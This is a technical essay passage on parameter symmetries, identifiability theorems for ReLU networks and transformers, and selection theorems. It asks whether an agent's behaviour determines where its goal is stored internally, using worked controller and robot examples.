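A neuron with input weight 2, bias $-2$ and output weight 3 contributes $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ to the output. Doubling the input weight and bias while halving the output weight gives $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(4x-4)$, which equals the original contribution for every $x$. Any positive factor works in place of 2, but a negative factor doesn't, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero.

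Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings. Shen (2023) points out in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* that reordering works for any nonlinear function the neurons share, while other parameter symmetries (changes of weights that preserve the network's function) depend on the nonlinear function used. For example, $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, so flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together preserves the network's function, but scaling them does not.

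These symmetries do little to hinder localization. If one neuron encodes a network's target, reordering changes the neuron's number and scaling changes the units in which it encodes the target. A researcher can find and overwrite the target in either version, but the size of the edit has to change with the scale. Adding 1 to the neuron's activation raises the output by 3 in the original network and by only 1.5 in the rescaled one.

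### Hidden symmetries

Some ReLU networks have further symmetries, which researchers call hidden. For every $x$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 1 = x.$$

The neurons on the left switch on or off at 0, and those on the right at 1. Reordering or scaling the neurons can't turn one pair into the other, because neither operation moves a neuron's threshold.

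The memoryless cart controller $u = \tfrac14(r - y)$ shows what this can do to a setpoint. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute it as

$$u = -\tfrac14\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(y-c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-y)\big] + \tfrac14(r-c)$$

for any number $c$. If $c = r$, the output bias vanishes and both neurons switch at the setpoint, so a researcher might conclude that the thresholds store the goal. If $c = 0$, only the output bias depends on the setpoint. If the setpoint is 10 and $c = 7$, the neurons switch at a position that has no significance for the task. The actions are the same in every case.

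A neuron that never switches on also has free weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a neuron with input weight 0. It outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or $-1$, and no scaling turns one bias into the other.

A neuron can also reverse direction if other neurons compensate. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) + z$, the contribution $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ equals $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-2x) + 6x - 6$. The original neuron responds when $x$ is above 1, and its replacement responds when $x$ is below 1. The rest of the network has to supply the remaining $6x - 6$. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses neurons that stay on for every input to supply the compensating term. So the side of the threshold on which a neuron responds can depend on the realization.

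### Recovering the weights from the bends

These cases arise only in special circumstances, such as when two neurons have the same threshold or one never changes state. Otherwise, a ReLU network's weights have measurable effects on its function. The graph of $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)$ is flat up to $x = 1$ and then rises with slope 6. The position of the bend gives the threshold, and the change of slope gives the product of the input and output weights. These two numbers are all that scaling preserves, so they are all that can be recovered about the neuron. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, earlier work established that for almost all weights, a network with one hidden layer has no symmetries beyond reordering and scaling.

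This can matter for a goal such as a setpoint. A heater that follows the rule $5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-y)$, where $y is the room temperature and $r$ is the setpoint, heats in proportion to the shortfall and does nothing when the room is warm enough. Its response bends at $r$, so in any network that computes this rule with a single hidden neuron, that neuron's threshold is $r$. The cart controller's response has no bend, which is why its thresholds were free.

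In deeper networks, the bends also reveal the order of the layers. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. A second-layer neuron receives the first layer's outputs, and the formula for those outputs changes at each of these lines, so the second-layer neuron's boundary changes direction where it crosses one. At such a crossing, the boundary that continues straight belongs to the earlier layer.

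Rolnick and Kording (2020) based a method for recovering weights on this geometry. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, restate the theorem behind it with its conditions. Within some region of inputs, every neuron's boundary must cross the boundary of every neuron in the next layer and show up as a bend in the final output. If two networks of the same architecture satisfy these conditions and compute the same function, their hidden layers match up to reordering and scaling, except that neurons in the last hidden layer may be reversed. The theorem leaves open whether a network that doesn't satisfy the conditions, with its bends arranged differently, could compute the same function.

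According to Grillo and Montúfar, Sussmann (1992) gave conditions under which a sigmoidal network (one built from S-shaped functions) with no redundant neurons is unique, and Fefferman (1994) gave conditions under which a tanh network's function determines its architecture and, up to the standard symmetries, its weights. The ReLU theorems take the numbers of layers and neurons as given, so Fefferman's result is stronger in that respect.

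### How many ReLU networks are identifiable

Earlier theorems on deep ReLU networks covered particular shapes, such as networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights. Any other weights in the same architecture that give the same function, including those outside Rolnick and Kording's conditions, differ from these only by reordering neurons and positive scaling.

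The theorem also gives the functional dimension of these architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. It equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output has 231 weights and biases and 20 hidden neurons, so its functional dimension is 211. The other 20 dimensions correspond to the scales of the hidden neurons, one for each neuron. By contrast, the linear controller with ten internal states had 120 weights, and its behavior left 100 dimensions undetermined.

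In an open set, any sufficiently small change to a point stays within the set. An open set can still be small, such as the numbers between 0.500 and 0.501. The theorem therefore shows that identifiable networks are not isolated cases, but it does not show that they are common or that training finds them. The proof constructs a network whose boundaries cross as required and in which at least one neuron in each layer is on for every input in the region, then uses the fact that small changes preserve these properties. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume and distribution of the identifiable set among their open questions.

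In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, summarized by Zhao and colleagues, the probability that a network had no hidden symmetry increased with the width of the input and the layers, and decreased with depth. Modern networks are both wide and deep, so these trends have opposite effects on that probability. Training also does not choose weights at random. For a ReLU neuron with one input and no bias, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the squared output weight minus the squared input weight constant. A neuron that starts with input weight 2 and output weight 3 keeps a difference of 5, while one that starts with 4 and 1.5 keeps a difference of $-13.75$. The two neurons compute the same function at the start, but they finish with different weights even if both learn the same new function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues find similar conserved quantities for some hidden symmetries and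 none for others.

An identifiable network must be minimal, because if fewer neurons could compute the same function, the leftover ones could have output weights of zero and any input weights. But Grillo and Montúfar show that a minimal network can still be unidentifiable, and that this too happens on an open set. Their result covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including input and output, and at least four in the last hidden layer.

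The construction relies on neurons that never switch off. A ReLU's output is never negative, so a neuron in the next layer with only positive weights and a positive bias is always on. It therefore acts as a linear unit, and two such neurons can be mixed. To see what this can do to a goal, suppose that one always-on neuron carries an estimated position $e$ and another a target $g$, both positive. The network has two outputs, an action $\tfrac12(g-e)$ and a display of $e$. An equivalent network has neurons that carry

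$$n_1 = e + \tfrac12 g, \qquad n_2 = \tfrac12 e + g,$$

and computes the action as $n_2 - n_1$ and the display as $\tfrac43 n_1 - \tfrac23 n_2$. In the original network, setting the target neuron to zero changes the action and leaves the display alone. In the mixed network, setting either neuron to zero disturbs both outputs.

The target is still accessible, however, because adding $\tfrac12$ to $n_1$ and 1 to $n_2$ raises it by 1 without changing the estimated position. After the mixing, no single neuron holds the target, but it still occupies a single direction in the space of the two activations, which a researcher who edits one neuron at a time would miss. Whether the goal counts as localized depends on whether a direction counts as a "small, specifiable part" of the network.

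Grillo and Montúfar prove minimality by counting dimensions. Mixing the two neurons removes two dimensions, so the functions in this family fill a space with two dimensions fewer than the architecture's maximum. Removing any hidden neuron lowers the dimension by at least three, so a smaller network of the same depth cannot compute most functions in the family. It also follows that we can infer little about the other networks of an architecture from finding one that is identifiable. For networks with polynomial activation functions, however, if one typical network is identifiable, then all typical ones are.

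Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks that are not identifiable even though each pair of consecutive layers is. One source of freedom in a deep network's weights is a first-layer neuron whose boundary lies entirely where every second-layer neuron is off. The output has no bend at that boundary, so the boundary can sometimes move without changing the network's function if later weights compensate. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-1.5)$ both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, although their first neurons switch at 0 and $-0.5$.

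### Bends too small to see

Exact identifiability can also be fragile. If the output weights in the pair $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ become 1 and $-0.999$, the function has slope 0.999 below zero and slope 1 above it. The bend at zero now determines both thresholds. The corresponding network with thresholds at 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 0.999\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) + 1,$$

has its bend at 1 instead. But the two functions never differ by more than 0.001. Mathematically each function fixes its thresholds, while a researcher who measures outputs to two decimal places couldn't tell the networks apart.

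This is likely to matter for trained networks. They usually have more neurons than the task needs, and training rarely sets the weights of the surplus neurons to exactly zero. Such a network may well be minimal in the strict sense, because every neuron contributes something. But if a much smaller network computes nearly the same function, many of the bends that identify the weights are tiny, so a theorem about exact equality offers little help in practice.

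### Mixing inside a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are full of places where nothing nonlinear separates two tables of weights. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the text. An attention head decides how much information one position should take from another. It computes a query vector from the receiving position and a key vector from the other, then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the two positions' vectors, this score is

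$$(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top} = x_i\,\big(W_Q W_K^{\top}\big)\,x_j^{\top},$$

up to a constant. Only the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ affects the score, so any invertible change to the queries can cancel against a matching change to the keys, as with the similarity transformations of linear controllers. For example, the query $(1, 2)$ and the key $(3, 1)$ give a score of 5. One mixing of coordinates turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 1)$, which also give 5.

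Zhao and colleagues describe the same freedom between the value weights, which determine what information a head picks up, and the output weights, which write it back. Swapping whole heads also leaves the network's output unchanged. If a head's queries and values each have 64 coordinates, the query-key and value-output freedoms contribute 4,096 dimensions each. In a model whose position vectors have 512 entries, such a head has 131,072 weights, so one sixteenth of its dimensions have no effect on its behavior. Many current models have less freedom between queries and keys because they rotate both by an angle that depends on position before comparing them. Only mixings compatible with these rotations leave the scores unchanged, but the freedom between values and outputs remains.

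A further symmetry affects the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Suppose every matrix that writes to the stream also applies some fixed rotation, and every matrix that reads from it first undoes that rotation. Each layer then receives the same numbers as before. The only obstacle is the rescaling that transformers apply to the vector before a layer reads it. A common version divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which a rotation doesn't change. For example, a rotation can turn $(3, 4)$ into $(5, 0)$, and both have length 5. If the rescaling also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, the next matrix can absorb these factors before the rotation is applied. So a target that occupies one coordinate of the stream in one transformer can be spread over hundreds of coordinates in an equivalent one.

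The rotation does not change the numbers that the nonlinear neurons between the attention layers receive, so each neuron still responds to the same inputs. A claim that one of these neurons carries a goal is therefore meaningful in a way that the same claim about a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a query is not. The function does not determine those coordinates, so their meaning depends on the particular realization.

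### Equivalent models and their last layers

The ReLU theorems compare networks of the same architecture. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask what two models must share inside if they behave identically but may have entirely different designs. Their answer concerns only the last hidden layer. Language models usually end with a table of weights, the readout, which turns the last hidden vector into one score for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Let $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$ be the two models' last hidden vectors for input $x$, and $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ their readouts. If the scores agree, then

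$$\Lambda_B\,h_B(x) = \Lambda_A\,h_A(x) \quad\text{for every input } x.$$

Suppose model B's readout loses no information, so that different hidden vectors always produce different scores. Some matrix $\Lambda_B^{+}$ then undoes it, which gives

$$h_B(x) = \Lambda_B^{+}\Lambda_A\,h_A(x).$$

The same matrix $\Lambda_B^{+}\Lambda_A$ converts A's hidden vector into B's for every input. The matrix is invertible if A's readout also loses no information and A's hidden vectors across all inputs span the whole space. If the readouts have biases, the conversion may also include a constant shift. Under these conditions, the two last layers are related by an invertible affine map.

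The assumptions are that the scores agree on every input under comparison, that the two last layers have the same width, that the hidden vectors span their space, and that neither readout loses information. The last condition is plausible for a language model, which has far more vocabulary scores than hidden coordinates. It fails for a cart controller with ten neurons in its last layer and one motor, because a single action doesn't determine ten activations. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version: if the outputs are nearly equal, the hidden vectors are related by a nearly linear map, with an error that depends on how well the readout preserves differences between hidden vectors.

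The condition on the readout makes the theorem strong, but it also limits what we can learn about goals from the theorem. If the readout loses no information, the last hidden vector can be computed from the scores, so the last layer holds no information that the outputs lack. An earlier layer may compute a target, use it to choose among candidate outputs, and pass on only the result. Lee and Kondor note that deeper layers need not have an affine relation.

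The theorem guarantees that the same information is available in both last layers. Interpretability researchers often use a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict some property of the input. Every linear probe on model A has a counterpart on model B that gives the same score for every input, but the two probes may rely on different coordinates. In a simulation with 64 hidden coordinates, Lee and Kondor predicted a target quantity from the coordinates and their products, then applied 20 random affine changes to the coordinates. A probe that used all the products could be converted exactly, with a largest error of about one part in $10^{11}$. But the target no longer seemed to depend on only a few coordinates, and a sparse probe restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered most in the original coordinates did far worse than always guessing the average.

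They also tested transfer between real models, which are not behaviorally equivalent. They trained probes for properties such as toxicity on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and fitted a linear alignment to Mistral-7B, a model from another developer, using activations of both models on the same unlabeled texts. They scored each transferred probe by how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.97 across five properties. On a model with random weights, four of the five scores were close to chance. The probe for attempts to circumvent a model's safety training dropped from 0.97 on Qwen to 0.67 on Mistral. The two models therefore share some linearly readable information, but much less than the theorem requires of equivalent models. The probes also tested for properties of the input text, not for goals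 that the model pursues.

### From recovered weights to a goal

If a ReLU network is identifiable, every network with the same architecture and function has the same neurons in the same layers, with the same connections up to scale. So if one neuron in the heater network switches at the setpoint, one neuron does so in all of them. Any claim about internal organization that does not depend on how neurons are numbered or scaled is true of all these networks or of none. For identifiable networks, behavior and architecture together would therefore be enough to determine whether a single neuron carries the setpoint.

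A different architecture can compute the same function through different steps. For instance, a deeper network can pass the temperature $y$ through $\mathrm{ReLU}(y-c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(c-y) + c$, which equals $y$ for any value of the first-layer threshold $c$, before it applies the heater rule. Behavior can at least sometimes rule out shallower designs. Grillo and Montúfar show that most architectures have an open set of weights whose functions no shallower network of any width can compute, unless the shallower network's weights contain special coincidences.

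With such coincidences, even the order of the computation can be ambiguous. Grillo and Montúfar give the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\{0,\ \max\{x_2 - x_1 + 1,\ -x_2\}\},$$

whose graph has three creases that meet above the point $(1, 0)$. They write down three networks that compute it, and in each a different crease comes from the first layer while the other two come from the second. One of the networks begins by testing whether $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive. Another begins by testing whether $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2 - 1$ are positive. If a researcher asked which distinction the computation makes first, the function alone could not supply the answer.

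The theorems also assume that the networks' outputs are equal on every possible input, or at least on a suitable region. Zhao and colleagues report that Bona-Pellissier and coauthors found conditions under which agreement on part of the input space is enough, but that part must include the bends that identify the neurons. A very small dataset barely constrains the weights. If a network only has to give the right output for a single input, then in many two-layer networks any invertible change to the first layer's weights can be offset by a change to the second's.

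Suppose all these conditions hold and a researcher has recovered every weight of the heater network. The hidden neuron switches at 4 degrees Celsius. The weights do not show what this threshold is for, just as the cart's setpoint could equally have been a sensor correction. It could be the temperature the system is meant to maintain, or the point below which the building's water pipes are at risk. Someone who knew how the network came to have this threshold might be able to choose between the two descriptions, for instance by checking whether training on a building with hardier pipes would have produced a lower one. The network has no input for the condition of the pipes, so no experiment on its inputs and outputs could check this.

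## What competent behavior forces an agent to contain

A selection theorem is a proof that any agent that performs well enough on a set of tasks must have a certain internal property. An agent's performance is easier to check than a network's complete function and architecture, which the identifiability theorems for ReLU networks start from. Selection theorems are the best argument that behavior reveals structure, because they hold for every architecture and the recent ones don't require a perfect agent.

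### Agents and lookup tables

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. John Wentworth clarified the question in 2022, and Alex Altair worked toward a formal version in 2024. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an internal structure that makes them agentic, which usually involves some search procedure. In the fullest version, that structure includes a model of the world, a representation of goals, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve them.

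The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every possible history of inputs. If a cart's sensor has 100 distinguishable readings, a table for histories of ten readings needs $100^{10}$ rows. If an engineer filled the table with the optimal controller's actions, it would behave identically to the controller but contain no estimate, setpoint or search.

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes two earlier responses to the problem of lookup tables. Altair excluded them from the question, while Garrabrant allowed the optimizer to be in the table's causal history. Garrabrant's response is plausible, since a table this good is unlikely to come about by chance. But it doesn't help find a goal inside a network, because every trained network has an optimizer in its history, the training procedure, whatever the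 network contains.

A table can also be too big to fit. Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, points out that a program that computes a function has a fixed length, however many inputs a tester tries, while a table needs an entry for every input and output. A table for $N$ different inputs with $N$ different outputs has $2N$ distinct entries. Even with the best possible compression, each entry takes about $\log_2(2N)$ bits, so the whole table takes at least

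$$2N\log_2(2N) \text{ bits}.$$

A 10,000-bit program that gives the right answer to 502 such inputs is therefore too short to be a table. A working table would need even more bits than the bound requires, because the bound leaves out the code that searches the table and decodes its entries. On this bound alone, a tester would need about 200 billion inputs to rule out a table in a network with a trillion 16-bit weights.

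Commenters objected that real programs mix calculation with lookup. A program might divide a number by 10, keep the remainder, and look up the remainder's square in a ten-row table. Harwood replied that such a program isn't purely a table, because its first step captures something real about the function. That seems right, but ruling out a table does little to show that a system is structured like an agent. The cart's one-line device, $u = \tfrac14(r-y)$, is far shorter than any table of its actions, and it contains neither an estimator nor a separate setpoint.

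### Language models as tables of shallow circuits

The March 2026 post tries to explain why the language models of early 2026 didn't seem to be almost uncontrollable optimizers. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems this capable would be. The post describes a language model as an enormous collection of short computations, or circuits, that together work like a lookup table. The input selects some circuits, and other circuits can use their outputs. The circuits share the model's units through superposition, so the model can hold far more circuits than it has units.

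The circuits have to be short because the model performs a fixed number of steps for each token (word or word fragment) it produces. In the largest GPT-3 model, a matrix multiplication adds up 12,288 products at a time, which takes 13 or 14 rounds if the additions are done in pairs. Each token then passes only about ten bits to the next round of computation, which leaves little room for an elaborate plan. The argument also rests on how models behave after failing at a problem. They often try one strategy after another and less often use details of the failure to form a complicated new one. If this picture is correct, there may be no single goal to find, and developers could align a model by deleting or weakening its bad circuits one at a time.

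Several replies to *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* challenge these inferences. Commenters pointed out that attention lets later positions read activations from earlier ones, so tokens are not a model's only memory. If an early layer computes a decision, later layers can use it at every following position without any token carrying it. Another reply was that short circuits, like logic gates, can be combined into almost any program. That includes a planner with a stored goal, so short parts don't rule one out. One commenter asked what it would mean for a circuit that does addition to be "aligned". The author conceded that the conclusions were much more speculative than the lookup-table model itself.

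The behavioral evidence is also weak, because a system with one stored goal and a poor planner would try strategies one after another too. The post infers a particular internal organization from what language models do, and the same kind of inference failed for the cart.

### Recovering a world model with either-or goals

Conant and Ashby (1970) made an early attempt to prove that competence requires structure. Their good regulator theorem states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) repeats Wentworth's criticism that the theorem proves much less. It shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions. That rule could be to take the same action in every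 state, so the "model" need not distinguish between states.

In *General agents contain world models*, another version of the same paper, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent observes them exactly, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent is a function that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. A goal can have several steps, and its depth is the number of steps. The agent is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. From such an agent they recover a world model, meaning the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

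The method is to give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot's button opens a door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each press. The robot's goal is to do one of the following:

- move left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most $k$ times;
- move right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than $k$ times.

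The first move commits the robot to one option. When $k = 6$, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so the robot should move right. When $k = 7$, the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so it should move left. An experimenter who tries every $k$ from 0 to 10 sees the robot switch from right to left between 6 and 7, and infers a probability of about 0.7 per press. With a hundred presses, the switch comes at about 70, which gives a more precise estimate.

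If $p$ is the true probability, the error of the recovered one is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Even a mediocre agent must encode accurate probabilities if it can handle long goals. For example, if an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent on all goals up to depth 10,001, its choices determine the door's probability to within 0.01.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state even if its policy gives no information about the transition probabilities. The cart's one-line device isn't a counterexample to the main theorem, because it pursues only one goal and can't receive an either-or goal.

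Real agents will rarely be competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents that weren't. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behavior in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent's policy encodes a partial world model even if the agent is competent only on average over a distribution of tasks.

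### What the recovered model implies about the inside

This procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it must give the same result for any two functionally equivalent agents. One robot might store the number 0.7. Another might keep a log of every button press and count how often the door opened whenever it receives a goal. A lookup table of goals and first moves would also yield 0.7, although it performs no calculation with probabilities. A researcher could change what the first robot "believes" about the door by overwriting one number, but making the same change in the table would mean editing many rows.

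Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. They say they aim to recover the environment's true dynamics rather than the subjective model that produces the agent's actions.

These two models can differ. Suppose a robot stores 0.6 as the door's probability but weights success by the right-hand option twice as heavily. At $k = 6$, it compares $2 \times 0.38$ with 0.62 and moves right. At $k = 7$, it compares $2 \times 0.17$ with 0.83 and moves left. In ten-press tests, it therefore makes the same choices as a robot that stores 0.7 and weights the options equally. The experimenter recovers 0.7 from both, because the error in the first robot's model cancels the bias in its goals. Longer tests would distinguish the two, since with a hundred presses the first robot would switch at about 62. But no test would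 distinguish the second robot from one that stores 0.3, the probability that the door stays shut, and adjusts every calculation to match.

### Bets and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results under weaker assumptions. The agent has to do well only on average over a set of tests, it may choose at random, and it may observe only part of the world's state. The proofs turn questions about the future into bets. A test specifies a sequence of actions and an event that may follow, such as pressing the button twice and seeing the door open both times. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, the actions are carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly.

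Let $m$ be the distance between the event's probability and $\tfrac12$, and let $w$ be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The agent's regret, the fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, is then

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For an event with probability 0.9, $m$ is 0.4 and the fraction is about 0.89. An agent that makes the worse bet one time in ten succeeds at a rate of 0.82, when the best possible rate is 0.90, so its regret is 0.08/0.90, or about 0.09. If all the tests are this lopsided and the average regret is 0.01, the agent makes the worse bet only about 1 percent of the time. But when an event has probability 0.52, even an agent that always makes the worse bet has a regret of only about 0.08. Low regret therefore constrains the agent mainly on tests where one bet is much better than the other.

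Bets of this kind reveal only whether a probability is above or below $\tfrac12$. An optimal agent bets on an event with probability 0.6 just as it does on one with probability 0.9. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an agent with no regret, the typical error of the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

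An agent can answer every such question perfectly and still not know some facts about the world. For example, a lamp might have two buttons and a hidden fair coin that decides whether it lights, whichever button the agent presses. In a second world, the second button reverses the coin's result. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both worlds, so an agent can do equally well in either without knowing which it is in. But if the first button has just lit the lamp, the second would also have lit it in the first world but not in the second. Nayebi uses an example of this form to show that an agent can be competent at these tests without knowing counterfactuals (what would have happened if it had acted differently).

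The theorem about memory has a short proof. Suppose a robot sees a green or a red light and then enters a corridor that looks the same after both. Turning left leads to the exit with probability 0.9 after green and 0.1 after red. The robot's memory is whatever it carries forward from its history. If its memory is the same after both lights, it must bet on the left turn with the same probability $q$ in both cases. Its regret is then $0.89(1-q)$ after green and $0.89q$ after red. The average is about 0.44 for any $q$, so a robot with a lower average regret over the two cases must have different memory states after the two lights.

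In its general form, the theorem says that the average regret is at least a constant times the share of tests on which the agent's memory merges two histories that need opposite confident bets. This constrains the inside of an agent, whatever its architecture or training. For example, a network that retains no information about the light can't do well.

But the theorem is about the agent's entire memory, so it allows the robot to record the light in one unit or in a faint pattern across a thousand.

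### Modules and recodings

Two further results come closer to describing an internal organization. In the first, Nayebi divides the tests into blocks, such as questions about the exit and questions about the robot's battery. Within each block, an agent with low regret must distinguish between histories that need opposite bets. Nayebi calls this informational modularity.

The constraint is weaker for rarer kinds of test. Suppose the clear-cut bets have odds of at least 9 to 1 and the average regret is 0.001. If a block makes up half of the tests, the agent's memory can merge histories that need opposite bets at most about 0.5 percent of the time in that block. If the block makes up only 1 percent of the tests, the limit rises to about 22 percent. So an agent can lack a distinction that matters only in rare situations and still have very low average regret.

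"Modularity" is a misleading word for this result, because the result does not imply that the agent has separate modules. A robot with one memory bit for the exit and another for the battery satisfies the condition. So does a robot with a single four-valued memory cell, with one value for each combination, and so does a robot that records its entire history and has no component devoted to either subject. Nayebi's discussion lists modular decomposition among the consequences of task demands, which can only mean that the information for each block is present.

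The second result compares two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests. Both have what Nayebi calls minimal memories, which separate histories only when the tests require it. Nayebi proves that, on the histories in the evaluation, each agent's memory state determines the other's, so the two memories are the same up to an invertible recoding.

The theorem allows competent agents to differ in whether a goal is localized, because it accepts any one-to-one translation between their internal states, however complicated. For example, it treats the two designs of the two-bit thermostat as equivalent, although one has a bit for the target and the other has a bit for whether the target matches the reading. The results for linear controllers and for the last layers of equivalent models allow less freedom, since they require the translation to be linear apart from a constant shift. The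 minimality condition further limits the theorem, since a trained network usually has room to store much that its tests don't cover.

### Goals given as inputs

In all of these theorems, the experimenter gives the agent its goal. The policy is a function of the history and the goal, and the proofs depend on changing the goal while holding everything else fixed. They therefore prove nothing about a goal that training has stored in the weights, because an agent with a single built-in goal has no input through which to receive another.

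Richens and colleagues compare three problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal. The proof that a competent agent encodes a world model therefore takes the goal as known, while methods for inferring the goal usually take the world model as known. Neither approach covers the case where a researcher has only the agent's behavior and wants to infer both.

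According to Richens and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine an agent's goal only from optimal policies in several environments. Even with those policies, it would describe what the agent pursues but would not locate the goal inside the network. Because it uses only the policies, it would give the same description for every functionally equivalent agent, whether or not the agent stores its goal in a single place.

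The theorems apply to goals that an agent must infer from its history. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label that identifies the task. The agent then observes only its own trajectory, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory. Nayebi has a related result for tests whose correct answers depend on a hidden regime. If two regimes require opposite confident bets on the same test, an agent with low regret must remember which regime it is in.

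Suppose a robot hears at the start of the day which of two parcels its owner wants. To predict correctly in a later test whether the owner will accept parcel A, the robot must still have that information in some form. This is the nearest the theorems come to showing that an agent must contain a goal. But the information could be anywhere in the robot's activations. It is also a belief about what the owner wants, and a robot could predict perfectly which parcel the owner will accept without trying to deliver it.

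### What a theorem about location would need

If a theorem assumes only facts about input-output behavior, its conclusions must hold for every functionally equivalent network. One network stores the cart's setpoint in a single bias, while another that takes the same actions splits it between two. Such a theorem therefore can't prove that the setpoint is localized without a further assumption that excludes some of the equivalent networks. Harwood's argument is a small example of adding such an assumption, because it combines behavior with program length to exclude tables.

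Both thermostat designs use two bits, so a limit on memory can't separate them, but a limit on wiring could. In the design that stores the target and the reading, the button changes only the target bit and a new reading changes only the reading bit. In the other design, a new reading can change both bits, and the thermostat needs extra connections to compare it with the old reading and update the bit that records a match. If the thermostat had only enough connections for the first design, its behavior would imply that one bit holds the target. A requirement to work despite noise would also favor the first design, because an error in the reading bit does not alter the target.

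However, wiring limits don't always favor separate parts. The cart's one-line device needs fewer connections than an estimator that feeds a regulator, and its setpoint exists only as the ratio of two parameters. Whether a limit localizes the goal therefore depends on the task. To apply such a theorem to a trained network, a researcher would also have to show that training imposed the limit the theorem assumes.

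## Networks built to behave alike and represent differently

The simplest way to test whether behavior reveals where a network keeps its goal is to build two networks that behave identically and make the same edit to both. Both networks here receive the estimated position $\hat x$ and the setpoint $r$, and have two linear hidden units. Network A gives each quantity its own unit:

$$h_1 = \hat x, \qquad h_2 = r, \qquad u = -\tfrac12\,(h_1 - h_2).$$

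Network B mixes them, as the always-on ReLU neurons did:

$$h_1 = \hat x + \tfrac12 r, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12 \hat x + r, \qquad u = -\tfrac12\,(2h_1 - 2h_2).$$

In B, $h_1 - h_2$ equals $\tfrac12(\hat x - r)$, so both networks take the action $\tfrac12(r - \hat x)$ for every estimate and every setpoint.

Setting $h_2$ to zero affects the two networks differently. Network A's action becomes $-\tfrac12\hat x$, which brings the cart to the origin, as one might expect after deleting a goal. Network B's action becomes $-\hat x - \tfrac12 r$, which brings the cart to $-\tfrac12 r$ with twice the original gain. If the setpoint was 10, the cart settles at $-5$.

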